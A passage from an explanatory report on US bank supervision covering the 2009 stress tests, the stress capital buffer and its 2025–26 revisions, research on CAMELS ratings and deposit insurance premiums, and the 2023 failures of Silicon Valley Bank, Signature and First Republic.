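For example, Regions Financial, a bank based in Alabama, had $7.6 billion of common equity and $116.3 billion of risk-weighted assets. In the worse scenario, it would lose $9.2 billion and have $3.3 billion of income to offset that, leaving $1.7 billion of common equity. The target, 4% of risk-weighted assets, was about $4.7 billion, so Regions was short by roughly $3 billion. The full calculation, which included taxes and dividends on preferred shares, came to $2.9 billion. Regions had already made up $0.4 billion of that in early 2009, so its published shortfall was $2.5 billion.

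Nine of the 19 firms needed no additional capital. The other ten had a combined shortfall of $185.0 billion at the end of 2008 and $74.6 billion by May 2009. Of that $74.6 billion, Bank of America needed $33.9 billion, Wells Fargo $13.7 billion and GMAC, a car lender, $11.5 billion.

Citigroup accounted for most of the fall from $185.0 billion. Its shortfall dropped from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion, partly because of an offer to exchange preferred shares for common ones. Such an exchange raises no new money, but it gives a bank more of the capital that absorbs losses first. The agencies considered this worthwhile because almost all the firms had enough Tier 1 capital in total, but too little of it was common equity.

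The ten firms had until 8 June to submit a plan and until 9 November to carry it out. The day before the results, Geithner, Bernanke and colleagues (2009) announced in *The Treasury Capital Assistance Program and the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that the Treasury would supply capital to firms that could not raise it privately. The test also restricted when firms could leave public support. Each of the 19 firms could repay the Treasury's earlier investment only if it would still meet the test's capital target afterwards and could sell long-term debt without a government guarantee.

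None of the ten applied for the promised capital. Ross, Rhee and Metrick report in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C* that nine raised what they needed privately and GMAC got public money through a separate programme for the car industry. By November the ten had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to a Federal Reserve statement reproduced by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2009).

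### Why publishing the shortfalls calmed markets

Supervisors keep bank ratings secret because they fear that publishing them could cause runs. But in 2009, during the financial crisis, they published the capital shortfalls that stress tests had found at ten large firms, and investors bought the firms' shares.

The Treasury's promise probably explains much of the difference. Suppose depositors learn that a bank would be $5 billion short in a severe recession. If nobody has promised to provide the money, each depositor has reason to withdraw before the others do. If the Treasury has promised to supply whatever private investors do not, the bank will get its $5 billion either way, and a depositor gains very little by withdrawing early. The promise also makes it easier for supervisors to report a large shortfall honestly, since publishing it is less likely to destroy the bank.

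The promise would have been less effective without the stress test results. Daniel Tarullo, a member of the Federal Reserve Board, said in a 2010 speech reproduced by ForexLive that the results showed investors who had expected the worst that the largest banks' capital needs were manageable. He thought investors believed the results partly because the agencies had published their assumptions and methods, and partly because some banks had done much better than others.

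Participation was also compulsory for all 19 firms, so being tested did not suggest that a firm was weak. Banks that applied to the Capital Purchase Program or borrowed from the discount window did so by choice, which could be read as a sign of weakness.

Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, later called the test "one of the critical turning points in the crisis" (HeraldNet, *Bernanke notes 'stress tests' show stronger banks*). He was judging his own agency's work, and the government was also guaranteeing banks' debts and lending on a huge scale at the time, so nobody can say exactly how much the test contributed. Ross and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report that the Federal Reserve cut billions of dollars from some of its initial shortfall estimates after banks objected.

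The test may have increased moral hazard too. Some critics thought that by testing every firm with more than $100 billion of assets and promising to cover any capital shortfall, the government had in effect published a list of banks it would not let fail. Moody's raised its ratings of the six largest US banks' deposits and senior debt because it expected the government to support them, and Standard & Poor's said its rating of Citigroup would have been four notches lower without public help. Higher ratings make borrowing cheaper, so the largest banks benefited from the backstop even when they did not use it.

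### Tests that come before the crisis

The Federal Reserve made the stress test annual. The Dodd-Frank Act required one set of tests, which measures how a severe recession would affect banks' capital. A second programme used the results to review each bank's plans to pay dividends and buy back its own shares, both of which use up capital that the bank might need later. In the first of these reviews, in 2011, the Federal Reserve published no results for individual banks. It also asked banks to do more of the work themselves. The New York Fed explained that supervisors who showed banks how to do every step would never learn whether the banks could manage alone.

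For several years the Federal Reserve used the tests as a gate. If a bank's planned payouts would leave it with too little capital in the assumed recession, the Federal Reserve could object to the plan. Since 2020 it has used the test to set the amount of capital that each large bank must hold all year, through a requirement called the stress capital buffer:

stress capital buffer = (capital ratio at the start − lowest capital ratio in the test) + (one year's planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)

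The capital ratio here is common equity divided by risk-weighted assets. If the formula gives less than 2.5%, the buffer is 2.5%. The bank's full requirement is then

required ratio = 4.5% + stress capital buffer + any surcharge for the very largest banks

Suppose a bank has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets and $24 billion of common equity, a ratio of 12%. In the stress test its ratio falls to 9%, and it plans to pay $1 billion in dividends, which is 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is the 3-point fall plus the 0.5% for dividends, or 3.5%. If no surcharge applies, its required ratio is the 4.5% minimum plus the buffer, or 8%. That is $16 billion, so the bank has $8 billion to spare.

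If the bank then switched to riskier loans that would lose another $2 billion after tax in the assumed recession, its ratio would fall to 8% in the test. Its buffer would rise to 4.5%, so it would need another $2 billion of capital. The test therefore works somewhat like a risk-based premium, except that the bank keeps the money to cover its own losses.

A bank that falls below its required ratio can stay open and keep lending, but it has to limit its payouts:

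| Share of the buffer the bank still has | Most it can pay out, as a share of recent income |
|---|---|
| More than 75%, up to 100% | 60% |
| More than 50%, up to 75% | 40% |
| More than 25%, up to 50% | 20% |
| 25% or less | Nothing |

If losses cut the example bank's capital ratio from 12% to 7%, the bank would have 2.5 points of its 3.5-point buffer left, or 71%, and could pay out at most 40% of its recent income. A ratio of 7% would normally be high enough to avoid prompt corrective action. The buffer makes the bank start saving capital well before it might need help from the state.

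### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Banks complained that the Federal Reserve kept important parts of its models secret and that the buffer moved too much from year to year. The tested banks' combined capital ratio fell by 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test and by 1.8 in the 2025 test, although the 2025 test covered fewer banks. Banking associations sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, arguing that it should have let the public comment on the models and scenarios.

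In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. If the example bank's ratio fell by 3 points in one year's test and 5 in the next, its buffer would rise from 3.5% to 5.5% under the current rules, and it would need another $4 billion of capital. With averaging, the buffer would be 4.5% in the second year, and the bank would need another $2 billion. The drawback is that a bank whose risk really had increased would have more time before it had to hold the full amount.

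In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and each year's scenarios for comment before using them. In February 2026 it decided to leave banks' existing buffers in place until 2027, so that it could calculate the next ones with models revised after public comment.

Publishing the models lets outsiders find mistakes and helps banks plan. But a bank that knows exactly how the Federal Reserve will calculate its losses can buy assets whose losses the models underestimate, much as an AI developer could train a model to do well on a published capability test. Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve Board, was among those who warned that banks could do this. If many banks bought the same assets, they would also be more likely to get into trouble at the same time.

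### How aided and tested banks behaved

Both the Capital Purchase Program and the stress tests relied heavily on capital ratios, and banks can sometimes improve a ratio without becoming safer. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) found that this happened at banks in the Capital Purchase Program. After approval, banks shifted toward riskier loans and securities, compared with applicants that the Treasury had not approved. Their capital ratios improved, but their share prices became more volatile and their estimated risk of default rose.

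The ratios didn't reflect the change because most of it took place within a single class of assets. Suppose the small bank, with $8 of capital and $70 of ordinary business loans, gets $2.10 of capital from the Treasury, which is 3% of its risk-weighted assets and the most a bank could usually get. It puts the money into government bonds, and its capital ratio rises from 11.4% to 14.4%. If it then replaces its borrowers with riskier ones, so that expected losses rise from 1% of its loans a year to 4%, the ratio stays at 14.4% because all business loans have the same weight. But those losses rise from $0.70 to $2.80 a year, an annual increase equal to the Treasury's whole investment. The bank would charge the riskier borrowers more, which might cover the extra losses in a normal year but probably not in a recession.

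It is hard to be sure that the aid caused the change, because the Treasury did not choose banks at random. Duchin and Sosyura dealt with this partly by using banks' political connections, based on their locations, to predict which banks would be approved. This works only if connections affected a bank's risk solely through approval. It also requires that connected banks were more likely to get the money, which could be true even if the records that the special inspector general checked showed no sign of it.

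Other studies have more mixed findings. *The Effect of TARP on Bank Risk-Taking* (Black and Hazelwood, 2013) found that new business loans became riskier at large aided banks but safer at small ones, compared with similar banks that got no aid. *Did TARP Reduce or Increase Systemic Risk?* (Berger, Roman and Sedunov, 2020) concluded that the aid reduced banks' contribution to the risk of the whole financial system, mainly because it gave them more capital. These findings can all be true, since a bank may make riskier loans and still be less likely to bring down other banks.

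The Treasury also wanted banks to keep lending in a recession, when many borrowers look risky, so the programme may have intended some of the added risk. That defence is weaker for the riskier securities, which did not necessarily help any new borrower.

The annual tests gave banks a different opportunity, because the calculation starts from their accounts on a known date. Cornett, Minnick and colleagues (2020), in *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, compared tested and untested banks quarter by quarter. The tested banks raised their capital ratios more in the quarter from which the test started, and the difference reversed afterwards. This looks like window dressing, a temporary improvement made for the examiner. But tested banks are much larger, so some of the difference may have had other causes.

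These tests predate the stress capital buffer, which removes part of the incentive. Suppose a bank loses 7 percentage points of capital in the test and must finish with at least 4.5%. Under the old gate, a bank that started at 11% would finish at 4% and fail, but it could pass by raising its ratio to 11.6% for one quarter. Under the buffer formula, leaving dividends aside, the bank must have 11.5% all year to avoid limits on its payouts, whatever ratio it starts the test with. It can still lower its requirement by selling risky assets just before the starting date and buying similar ones afterwards, because the test would then show a smaller fall in capital.

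## 1998 to 2025: studies of how well ratings and premiums work

It makes sense to tie support to a rating only if the rating tracks risk, and to charge for risk only if banks respond to the charge. Economists have tested both assumptions, often with confidential ratings from supervisors' records.

### How fast a rating goes out of date

A rating describes a bank on one date, but the FDIC and the Federal Reserve may rely on it for a year or more. In *Predicting Bank Failures*, Cole and Gunther (1998) found that ratings become noticeably less informative from the second or third quarter after examiners assign them. Their earlier paper, *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (1995), written before CAMEL became CAMELS, describes a test of this kind in detail.

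For their 1995 paper, Cole and Gunther took the ratings of 9,880 US banks at the end of 1987. Between April 1988 and March 1990, 244 of these banks failed. Cole and Gunther wanted to know how many of the 244 had been rated near the bottom of the scale.

For comparison, they ranked the same banks with a statistical model that used seven figures from banks' published accounts, each as a share of assets: capital, profits, securities, large certificates of deposit, and three measures of bad loans and repossessed property. They estimated how the 1985 figures related to failures from 1986 to early 1988, and then applied the results to the 1987 figures. They counted the failures among the riskiest 10% of banks on each ranking.

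| Date of the figures behind the rating | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters of 1987 | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters of 1987 | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any time in 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Ratings up to two quarters old did as well as the model. When older ratings were included, the model did clearly better, because banks file new accounts every quarter whether or not an examiner has visited.

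Both methods also raised many false alarms. Each put 988 of the 9,880 banks in its riskiest 10%. The model's list included about 215 of the banks that failed and the ratings' list included about 181, so roughly four in five banks on each list survived. Denying support to every bank on one of these lists would have excluded about 800 banks that did not fail.

The comparison may be unfair to examiners. In the version of the paper published in the Dallas Fed's *Financial Industry Studies* (1995), Cole and Gunther point out that banks often had to correct their accounts after an examination, so the model may have used information that examiners had uncovered. Ratings also have only five grades, so Cole and Gunther had to break ties by averaging the components, although examiners do not intend that average as a ranking. Supervisors also try to save the banks they rate badly, and when they succeed,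 the rating looks like a wrong prediction.

The model's own weakness is that it needs data on about 50 to 100 failures, and only 11 banks failed in 1994. The FDIC had the same problem with its 2006 premium formula.

A bank examined only every 18 months spends two-thirds of its time with a rating more than six months old. The ratings that supervisors used to sort applicants for public capital in 2008 and 2009 were nine months old on average, older than the age at which the model began to outperform ratings.

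### The same bank under state and federal examiners

Even a recent rating may depend on who gives it. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns at many state-chartered banks on a schedule the bank does not control, so there is no reason for a bank to be in worse shape whenever the federal examiners arrive. This makes it possible to compare the two examiners' ratings of the same bank. Comparing banks under strict supervisors with banks under lenient ones would prove little, because a bank can choose its supervisor by choosing its charter.

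*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published as a journal article in 2014) used this rotation to compare federal and state examiners' ratings from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of upgrades. On average, ratings got worse after a federal examination and partly recovered after the next state one. Federal and state examiners disagreed most about management, the component that depends most on judgment.

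Banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios during federal examiners' turns. Some of the changes in profits and bad loans began in the two quarters before the federal examiners came. If banks were preparing for the stricter examiner, the true difference between federal and state examiners is larger than the measured one.

This evidence doesn't show whether the federal examiners were right or too harsh, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings with other signs of bank trouble. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed, where banks had repaid less of their crisis aid and where the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at bigger discounts. A bank whose gap was one standard deviation wider was also about 40% more likely to become a problem bank later.

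This suggests that state regulators are lenient, but the evidence is only correlational. A local slump could weaken banks and also make state officials reluctant to press them. High local unemployment had the strongest correlation with lenient state ratings of any factor the economists examined. State agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. The economists found no evidence that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of working for them.

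The study covers only banks that were rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, because weaker banks leave the rotation. It therefore measures disagreement about whether a sound bank has started to weaken. Examiners may agree more about a bank that is clearly in poor condition.

### How much depends on the individual examiner

Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, studied 2,272 individual lead examiners and 13,020 examinations between 1998 and early 2020. They predicted each composite rating from the bank's accounts, its state and the date. If the prediction was 2.1 and the examiner gave a 3, the examiner was 0.9 points tougher than predicted.

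A single difference like this might reflect something the examiner noticed at the bank. But examiners rotate among the banks in their area, so no examiner should consistently get worse banks than their colleagues. If one examiner's ratings are repeatedly tougher than predicted, that examiner is probably stricter than others.

The economists then simulated how often an examiner's personal discretion changes the rating. Of 1,000 banks that would get a 2 without it, 42 would get a 3 or worse because of the examiner they drew, 50 would get a 1, and 908 would still get a 2. A single composite rating is therefore fairly dependable. But banks are examined many times, and if each draw is independent, a bank that deserves a 2 every time has about a 35% chance of getting at least one 3 or worse in ten examinations.

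At current rates, a bank that pays the minimum premium of 5 basis points would pay at least 8 if examiners downgraded it to a rating of 3. On an assessment base of $1 billion, that is an extra $300,000 a year.

The effects on the bank's business are larger. *Noisy Experts?* estimates that a rating one full grade worse, purely because of a tough examiner, leads a bank to raise its capital by 24% of the sample median within a year and to cut its loan growth sharply. The effects were still visible three years later. Banks in states with unpredictable examiners also held more capital and lent less even before any downgrade, although states differ in many ways that could explain this.

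Much of the disagreement comes from how examiners combine the components. They gave management about half the weight in the composite, compared with 25% in the FDIC's premium calculation, and the weight varied between examiners. Suppose two examiners both rate a bank 3 for management and 2 for everything else. One gives management 40% of the weight, gets 2.4 and assigns a composite of 2, while the other gives it 60%, gets 2.6 and assigns a 3. Silicon Valley Bank had these same component ratings, and a composite of 3, before it failed in 2023.

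One remedy would be to take away examiners' discretion, so it matters whether their judgment adds anything. This is hard to test because a bank that gets a bad rating becomes more cautious, which can make the warning look mistaken. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues got around this by studying loans that the bank had made before the examination and could not easily change. The part of the rating that the accounts did not explain helped predict which of these loans would go bad. Examiners evidently learn things that the accounts don't show, and their ratings outperform a simple statistical model.

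However, examiners who used the most discretion, departing furthest from the figures, predicted no more accurately than the rest. A fixed set of weights on the same six components predicted loan performance better than the composite ratings examiners chose. This is a good argument for telling examiners how much weight to give each component, while still letting them judge the components.

The economists at first declined to test examiners against advanced algorithms because, they said, AI was improving too fast for the result to mean much. They made the comparison in a revised version of the paper, *Weighted Noise*, and found that machine-learning models beat the ratings at narrow forecasting tasks but did not reproduce examiners' overall assessments.

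Timing probably explains most of why ratings beat a simple model in the newer study but lost to one in Cole and Gunther. The newer study tests each rating when it is fresh, and Cole and Gunther also found fresh ratings at least as good as their model. The studies also predict different outcomes, bad loans in the newer one and failure in Cole and Gunther, and a bank can have many more bad loans without failing.

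The newer study excludes the very largest banks, which have no regular rotation. It also includes no cases where two examiners independently rated the same bank at the same time, which would have been the most direct test of whether examiners agree.

### Whether supervisors see failures coming

Inconsistent ratings would matter less if supervisors still caught the banks that were about to fail. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) used confidential records of commercial bank examinations from 2000 to 2023 and found that ratings strongly predicted failure within a year. As failure approached, examinations became more than twice as frequent and more than twice as long. Over 80% of failed banks had already received a public enforcement order, compared with 35% of banks that did not fail.

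Prompt corrective action, the restrictions that Congress tied to capital in 1991, played a smaller part. Only about a quarter of failing banks were subject to it before they failed. Its triggers depend on reported capital, and troubled banks report their losses late. Correia and colleagues found that banks often corrected their accounts just after an examination. These corrections could explain up to half of the fall in a bank's capital ratio in the five years before failure. Without the examiners, restrictions based on capital ratios would have taken effect even later.

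The accuracy of the ratings is less impressive than it sounds, because supervisors usually decide when a bank fails, and depositors rarely force the decision by running first. A bank may therefore get a 5 shortly before it fails because officials are already preparing to close it. *Supervising Failing Banks* adds in its revised abstract that closures usually follow from a bank's reported capital, which supervisors help to determine by making banks recognise losses.

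The same three economists also found, in *Failing Banks* (2024), that US bank failures from 1863 to 2023 were highly predictable from the banks' own finances, even when there was no deposit insurance or central bank. Losses typically followed fast lending growth financed with less stable money than ordinary deposits. Supervisors still have to act on these warning signs, which may be harder than recognizing them.

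Correia and colleagues again used the rotation of state and federal examiners, this time to test whether supervisors' actions make a difference. Some banks happened to have a stricter examiner early in the 2008 crisis. Supervisors soon ran short of staff and concentrated on banks they had already marked as troubled, so the examiner a bank had early on affected how closely they watched it for the rest of the crisis.

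Banks that drew the stricter examiner recognised more losses and paid out less in dividends. Stricter supervision also raised their probability of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 3.4%.

Banks that failed under strict supervision closed around a year sooner. The insurance fund's losses on them were around 9% lower relative to assets, which the economists consider sizable compared with an average loss of about 23% of assets. Some of the saving may have come from closing banks that were already in better condition. It is hard to say how many of the additional banks that closed could have recovered if supervisors had waited.

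The strictly supervised banks also cut lending of every kind, including business loans, which had lower default rates in the crisis. Losing that credit in a recession can harm borrowers, so the economists accept that some temporary leniency may be justified.

*Inconsistent Regulators* found more failures in states with lenient examiners, whereas this study found that strict examiners caused more. Both findings can be right, because a strict examiner in a crisis closes insolvent banks that a lenient one would leave open, while years of leniency beforehand may allow more banks to become insolvent. The crisis study is stronger evidence of cause and effect because strict examiners were assigned to banks by rotation, whereas lenient regulators were not assigned to states at random.

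### Whether premiums change what banks do

The effect of premiums is hard to isolate because a downgraded bank may be reacting to the higher premium, the enforcement order, the loss of cheap Federal Reserve credit or all of these.

In *How Country and Safety-Net Characteristics Affect Bank Risk-Shifting*, Hovakimian, Kane and Laeven (2002; journal version 2003) compared banks in 56 countries during the 1990s. Risk shifting means taking more risk at the insurer's expense, without adding enough capital or paying a high enough premium to make up for it. They found that formal deposit insurance tended to increase risk shifting, but by less where the scheme had features that control losses, such as risk-sensitive premiums, coverage limits, and coinsurance, which leaves depositors with part of any loss.

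This is evidence for risk-based premiums, but countries do not adopt them at random. A government that takes the trouble to design them may also have better supervisors. The same study found that deposit insurance did harm in countries with much corruption and little political or economic freedom, so its effects also depend on a country's institutions.

Experience with such premiums was also limited in the 1990s, because much of Europe had not yet adopted them and most US banks paid nothing after 1996.

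A cleaner test came in April 2011, when the FDIC extended premiums from domestic deposits to nearly all of a bank's borrowing. In *The 2011 FDIC assessment on banks' managed liabilities*, Kreicher, McCauley and McGuire (2013) treated the change as a tax on wholesale funding, which is money that banks borrow in financial markets and that lenders can withdraw quickly. They found that US-chartered banks moved towards more stable deposits. Banks also passed the cost on to wholesale lenders by paying them less interest.

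A charge of a few basis points can change how a bank funds itself when the profit margin on the borrowed money is thin. Suppose a bank borrows $10 billion overnight at 0.10% and leaves the money at the Federal Reserve at 0.25%. It makes $15 million a year. An assessment of 5 basis points would take $5 million of that, and one of 15 basis points would take all of it.

The 2011 change did not necessarily make the financial system safer. Central Banking's *BIS paper finds higher US bank taxes may have only moved stability risk* (2013) described the effect on stability as mixed. Risk could have moved to the US branches of foreign banks, most of which have no FDIC insurance and so pay no assessment. Because the change charged banks for the amount they borrow, their response to it is weak evidence about whether they would make safer loans to get a lower rate.

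### The premium compared with the gain from risk

Risky loans usually offer much wider margins than overnight borrowing. A small bank with good ratings, an assessment base of $1 billion and capital of about 10% of its assets has about $1.11 billion in assets. If it moves a tenth of them, or $111 million, from loans on existing commercial property to construction loans, the 2016 formula adds about $305,000 a year to its premium.

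The increase in the premium equals 0.27% of the loans the bank has moved. If construction loans earn one percentage point more after normal losses, the bank earns an extra $1.11 million a year and keeps about $805,000 of it after paying the higher premium. The premium would deter the bank only if the extra return were below 0.27 percentage points.

The construction loans may lose much more in a property slump, but the insurer would bear much of that loss. Merton's option formula gives the value of this protection. The table compares the increase in that value when the volatility of a bank's assets doubles from 3% to 6% with the largest possible increase in a small bank's initial premium rate under the current limits. All figures are in basis points.

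| Deposits per $100 of assets | Rise in the value of the insurance | Largest premium rise if the rating stays at 1 or 2 | Largest premium rise at any rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 10 | 13 | 27 |
| $95 | 62 | 13 | 27 |

If the bank had $10 of capital for every $100 of assets, the FDIC could in principle charge enough to cancel the gain. At $5, even moving the bank from the lowest rate to the highest would not be enough. Insurance on $1 billion of deposits at that level of capital would be worth another $6.2 million a year, but the premium could rise by at most $2.7 million. In practice, the premium would probably rise by less, since the formula does not measure volatility directly.

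At the highest initial rate of 32 basis points, the small bank with $92 of deposits would pay 29 cents, while its owners gain $4 on average from the gamble. Premiums of this size can discourage moderate risks at banks with plenty of capital, but they are much too small to stop a weak bank from gambling, so capital rules and examiners have to do that.

Lower premiums are probably not enough to explain why banks raise capital in response to tougher examiners. If a bank with an assessment base of $1 billion and $100 million of capital raised its capital by 24%, it would need another $24 million. Returning from a rating of 3 to a 2 would save it perhaps $300,000 a year in premiums, or 1.25% of the new capital, and few shareholders would put in the money for that return alone. The bank is more likely to be responding to pressure from its supervisor, or to the prospect of losing quick approvals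 and easy access to Federal Reserve loans.

Researchers could separate the effect of the premium from these other pressures by comparing banks on either side of the FDIC's minimum rate. A bank whose formula result is well below the minimum can take a little more risk without paying a higher premium, but a bank just above it pays more for any added risk. Both can have a rating of 2 and face the same capital rules. If premiums influence lending, the bank above the minimum should become more cautious about construction loans after July 2016, when the new formula began to charge for them, and the bank below it should change less. The comparison would need care because banks above the minimum are riskier to begin with and their examiners may already be pressing them to change.

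## 2023 to 2026: three bank failures and the revision of ratings and premiums

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank for technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023 after a run by its depositors. Signature Bank of New York failed two days later, and First Republic Bank of San Francisco failed on 1 May. Together, the three failures cost the Deposit Insurance Fund more than $30 billion, according to a letter from Senators John Hickenlooper and Elizabeth Warren (U.S. Senate, 2026). When the runs began, none of the three had a composite rating of 4 or 5, so none was on the FDIC's list of problem banks.

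### How SVB failed

SVB's deposits grew from about $45 billion in 2017 to more than $200 billion in March 2022. Interest rates were low for most of that time, and the bank put much of the money into long-term government bonds and mortgage securities. These lost value when the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. By the end of the year, the securities that SVB had said it would hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, a gap almost as large as its $15.5 billion in capital.

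A bank that intends to keep a bond until it matures does not have to deduct such losses from its capital. SVB therefore still counted as well capitalised, and prompt corrective action never applied to it.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2 billion of new capital. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion the next day, a quarter of all deposits, and another $100 billion the morning after. These figures come from the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), which also reports that about 94% of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit. Supervisors and managers had both seemed to assume that these customers were loyal and would stay.

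### The ratings before the runs

Supervisors released many of the banks' confidential ratings afterwards, in reviews of their own work.

| Composite CAMELS rating | SVB | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| End of August 2022 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Start of March 2023 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Date of failure | 10 March 2023 | 12 March 2023 | 1 May 2023 |

SVB's rating of 2 was badly out of date by the time examiners changed it in August 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* lists an examination report from May 2021, 15 months before the downgrade, and SVB's assets doubled during 2021. Examiners lowered the management rating to 3 and left the other components at 2. They were preparing to downgrade the rating for sensitivity to market risk when the bank failed.

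The FDIC had rated Signature's liquidity a 3 for several years but did not lower the bank's composite rating until the day before it closed. In its review of the failure, the FDIC partly blamed a shortage of examiners in New York, where an average of about 40% of the posts for supervising large banks had been vacant or filled by temporary staff since 2020.

SVB's supervisors had not been idle. The Federal Reserve issued 54 formal findings to the bank and its parent company from 2019 onwards, each requiring them to fix something. Sorted by subject, the 31 still open on the day SVB failed look like this:

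| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Computer systems, data security and outside suppliers | 15 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
| Lending procedures and loss estimates | 3 |
| Board, internal audit and overall risk management | 3 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Trust services | 1 |
| Interest rate risk | 1 |

Examiners issued their one finding about interest rates in November 2022, and it concerned SVB's model of interest-rate risk. They had issued the six findings on liquidity a year earlier, citing problems with the bank's emergency funding plan and internal stress tests, among other things. Well before SVB failed, then, examiners had found one of the two weaknesses that destroyed it, but they did not lower its liquidity rating.

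The Federal Reserve's review gives several reasons for the slow response. Supervisors told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Between 2016 and 2022 the banking industry's assets grew by 37%, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%.

A size threshold made things worse, because stricter supervision began at $100 billion of assets, which SVB crossed in February 2021. Senior officials had not wanted supervisors to apply the tougher standards early, and the new team took over without a proper plan for the change. Staff called this transition a "cliff effect". The Federal Reserve Board also grades the regional Reserve Banks on their supervision each year, and it rated the relevant San Francisco programmes "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022.

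### What the downgrade cost SVB

The FDIC keeps each bank's premium rate confidential, but its published schedule indicates the range SVB could have paid. The bank's assessment base was roughly $195 billion. Initial rates in 2022 ran from 3 to 30 basis points, which on that base is $58 million to $585 million a year. The FDIC's loss on SVB, which it put at $16.1 billion in May 2023, equals more than 27 years of premiums at the highest initial rate.

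The scorecard for large banks also shows that the downgrade of August 2022 can have added little to SVB's premiums compared with the roughly $1.5 billion its parent company earned that year. If SVB had a 2 on every component and a total score of 50, a downgrade to 3 for management would have raised its weighted CAMELS average to 2.25 and its total score to about 52. Its rate would have risen from about 6.8 to 7.4 basis points, costing it another $12 million a year. If the total score had started at 85, the extra cost would have been about $35 million a year.

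### Covering the uninsured depositors

The 1991 Act requires the FDIC to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank, which normally leaves uninsured depositors to bear part of the loss. Under the systemic risk exception, the FDIC may depart from this rule when following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary must then agree after consulting the president.

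Officials used the systemic risk exception for SVB and Signature on Sunday 12 March. All depositors had access to their money on Monday morning, but shareholders and many bondholders got no protection.

The cost to the FDIC was far higher than it would have been under the ordinary rule. If SVB's insured and uninsured depositors had shared a loss of $16.1 billion in proportion to their deposits, the FDIC would have borne about $1 billion, because it insured only about 6% of the money. Uninsured customers would have lost about 10 cents on the dollar. Officials feared that uninsured depositors at other banks would then have withdrawn their money too. Nobody can test whether they were right, but customers were already leaving other regional banks that weekend.

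First Republic did not need the exception. JPMorgan Chase bought it from the FDIC and took over all its deposits, insured and uninsured.

### The special assessment

When officials use the systemic risk exception, the law requires the FDIC to recover the loss from the industry through a special assessment. In November 2023 the FDIC estimated that protecting uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature had cost $16.3 billion. It decided to charge each banking organisation 3.36 basis points a quarter on its uninsured deposits above $5 billion, for eight quarters starting in 2024, and expected 114 organisations to pay.

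The first $5 billion of each bank's uninsured deposits was exempt, so a bank with $300 million of them paid nothing. A bank with $25 billion paid 3.36 basis points a quarter on the remaining $20 billion, which came to about $6.7 million a quarter and $54 million over two years.

Basing the charge on uninsured deposits was somewhat fair, since banks with many uninsured depositors had the most to gain from stopping the panic. But SVB and Signature, whose failures had caused the loss, paid none of it. The FDIC also used uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, so no bank could reduce its bill by finding more stable funding afterwards.

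Banks that expect to pay again after the next rescue have only a small incentive to become more careful. Officials had last used the exception in the 2008 crisis, about 15 years earlier. A bank that expects one such charge every 15 years faces an average cost of about 1.8 basis points a year on its uninsured deposits, too little to outweigh much profit.

### The emergency lending programme

The Federal Reserve opened the Bank Term Funding Program on the same Sunday. It lent for up to a year against government bonds and government-backed mortgage securities, and any bank that qualified for primary credit could use it. The Treasury promised to cover up to $25 billion of losses.

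Unusually, the programme valued collateral at face value rather than market price. Suppose a bank holds a bond that will pay $100 at maturity but would sell for only $85 today. The discount window would normally lend a little less than $85 against it, whereas the new programme lent the full $100. A bank could therefore pay departing depositors without selling its bonds at a loss. If the bank had failed while the bond was still worth $85, the Federal Reserve would have had to claim the other $15 from the bank's remaining assets or from the Treasury.

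The interest rate on the loans later turned out to be too low. It followed market expectations of short-term rates over the next year, and by January 2024 markets expected cuts. Banks could borrow at about 4.9% and leave the money at the Federal Reserve for 5.4%, earning about $5 million a year on every $1 billion. Borrowing rose to around $168 billion, although the panic was long over. The Federal Reserve raised the loan rate that month and stopped offering the loans in March 2024. Before 2003, banks could make the same kind of profit from its ordinary discount window loans.

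### Whether limits set in advance can hold

Over one weekend in March 2023, the government relaxed two limits it had announced long before. It had said it would insure only $250,000 per depositor and lend only up to the market value of collateral. Large depositors now have reason to expect to be protected again, at least at a bank whose failure might frighten customers of other banks, so they have less reason to check how their bank is run.

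Access to Federal Reserve loans still depended on a bank's supervisory rating. First Republic lost about $100 billion of deposits in the first quarter of 2023 and survived for several weeks on loans, many of them from the Federal Reserve. In late April, Bloomberg reported that the FDIC was considering a downgrade that could limit this borrowing. A composite rating of 4 would normally have ended First Republic's access to both primary credit and the new Bank Term Funding Program. This gives examiners a strong reason to hesitate before recording the true condition of a bank that relies on these loans.

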